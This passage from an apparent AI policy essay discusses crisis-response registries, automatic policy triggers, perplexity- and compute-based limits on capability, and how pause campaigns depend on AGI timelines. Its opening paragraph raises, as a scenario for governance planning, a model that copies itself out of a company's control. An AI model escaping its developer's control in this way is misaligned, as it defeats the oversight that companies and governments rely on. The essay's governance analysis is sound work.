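Mengesha argues that the companies' triggers are too internal, because each covers one kind of danger at one company and is based on the assumption that prevention will work. None covers, for example, a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. Rival companies, cloud providers, governments and others who would have to respond would be discussing it for the first time during the crisis. Anthropic has also said that it could lower some required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. That rule is public and conditional, as Mengesha wants rules to be, but it allows weaker protection when another developer behaves badly.

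Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An authority would write a set of scenarios, and each company or agency would file a plan saying what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Officials could check the plans for gaps and contradictions before anything went wrong. A company might have to post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. This would make promises more believable, but he expects resistance, because companies would bear the costs while everyone shared the benefits, and because vague plans leave managers free to bargain.

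Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a similar framework for ministries, courts and regulators that use AI, intended to work whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. Certain AI abilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger tighter access, independent review or suspension, and officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework. At METR's latest rate, the length of task AI could do would roughly triple in six months, so reviewing every three months looks safer.

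Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic policy triggers work. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them. Sarma and colleagues would instead use milestones to prompt a fresh assessment, not a fixed response. This avoids overreacting to a meaningless test score, but it also lets a government keep reassessing without ever acting. A sensible compromise would be to automate cheap and reversible steps, such as an independent review, and leave the rest to judgement.

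### Limits on how capable AI may become

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed using a shared measure to limit AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to superintelligence and to add safeguards before each advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure eight days earlier.

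Pachocki chose perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice among 8 equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most of what AI can do comes from training it to predict a huge amount of text, so progress in prediction is the key to progress in AI. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

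Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve problems and write code. Developers can change a model's loss by altering the training or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

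The Japanese news site oaoage lists some of the figures behind the first objection. The index in the table combines results from many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit just below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss while their index rose from 130 to 140. Companies measure loss with their own code, so only the trends are comparable between companies. Setting one limit for all of them would first require a shared test.

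These are serious problems for a limit based on loss alone, though Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, also allows for other measurements. The alternatives have weaknesses too. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They admit that counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest definition and the hardest to evade, but they exclude some safety and product work so that companies have a use for the rest of their computers. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

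A limit on computing power also does not account for better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure for this purpose but thinks it is much better than computing power, because a lot of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computers more efficiently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. A developer would find it harder to distort all of these measures than just one, but none yet has an agreed level at which work must stop.

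### Whether a pause suits every timeline

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say that timelines are largely irrelevant to their position. If building more powerful AI is already too dangerous, they argue, the right demand is the same whether AGI is two years away or twenty. They add that a plan is probably fragile if it has to change with every new model. MIRI's call for a halt relies on similar reasoning.

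The argument is right about the goal. For someone who thinks a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, the benefit is ten percentage points whenever AI arrives. But the case for the goal depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If a pause would only cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, the benefit may not justify delaying new medicines by ten years. The campaigners' case therefore depends on an estimate of the danger instead of the date, and people disagree about the danger at least as much.

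Getting a pause also takes time. Ireland first proposed an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the resulting treaty came into force 12 years later. On the invented forecast, an AI treaty that took as long would have less than a 50% chance of arriving before AGI. A frightening incident could make governments move much faster, and campaigning now would leave them better prepared to respond to one. Still, a campaigner who expects AGI in two years should probably focus more on the few companies and governments that could stop quickly, while one who expects it in twenty can try to build a mass movement.

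If advanced AI arrives late, a pause that started in 2027 might have to last for decades, and it would get harder to enforce as algorithms improved. If they kept improving threefold a year, a training run just under a fixed limit on computing power could, after five years, match one that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. A pause would probably slow that improvement, because researchers need large experiments, but governments would still have to keep lowering the limit. Unless the agreement covered chip factories, a compute overhang would also grow during the pause.

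Timing matters too if a pause can't last forever. Safety researchers could learn more from a year with models close to human level than from a year with much weaker ones. Stopping too early might therefore use up political support when a pause would help research least, but stopping too late could be fatal. OpenAI's stepwise limits are meant to avoid choosing a single moment, but they need a measure that works.

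The case for preparing for a pause depends less on when AGI arrives than the case for pausing does. The "off switch" that MIRI proposed as a fallback is one such preparation. Sarma and colleagues list similar investments they consider worthwhile whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including government experts, independent testing, ways to track progress, and places for countries to negotiate. These cost little compared with a halt, so a government would have little to regret if AGI took until 2060. They could still come too late if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, so Sarma and colleagues advise starting immediately with whatever governments can do fastest.
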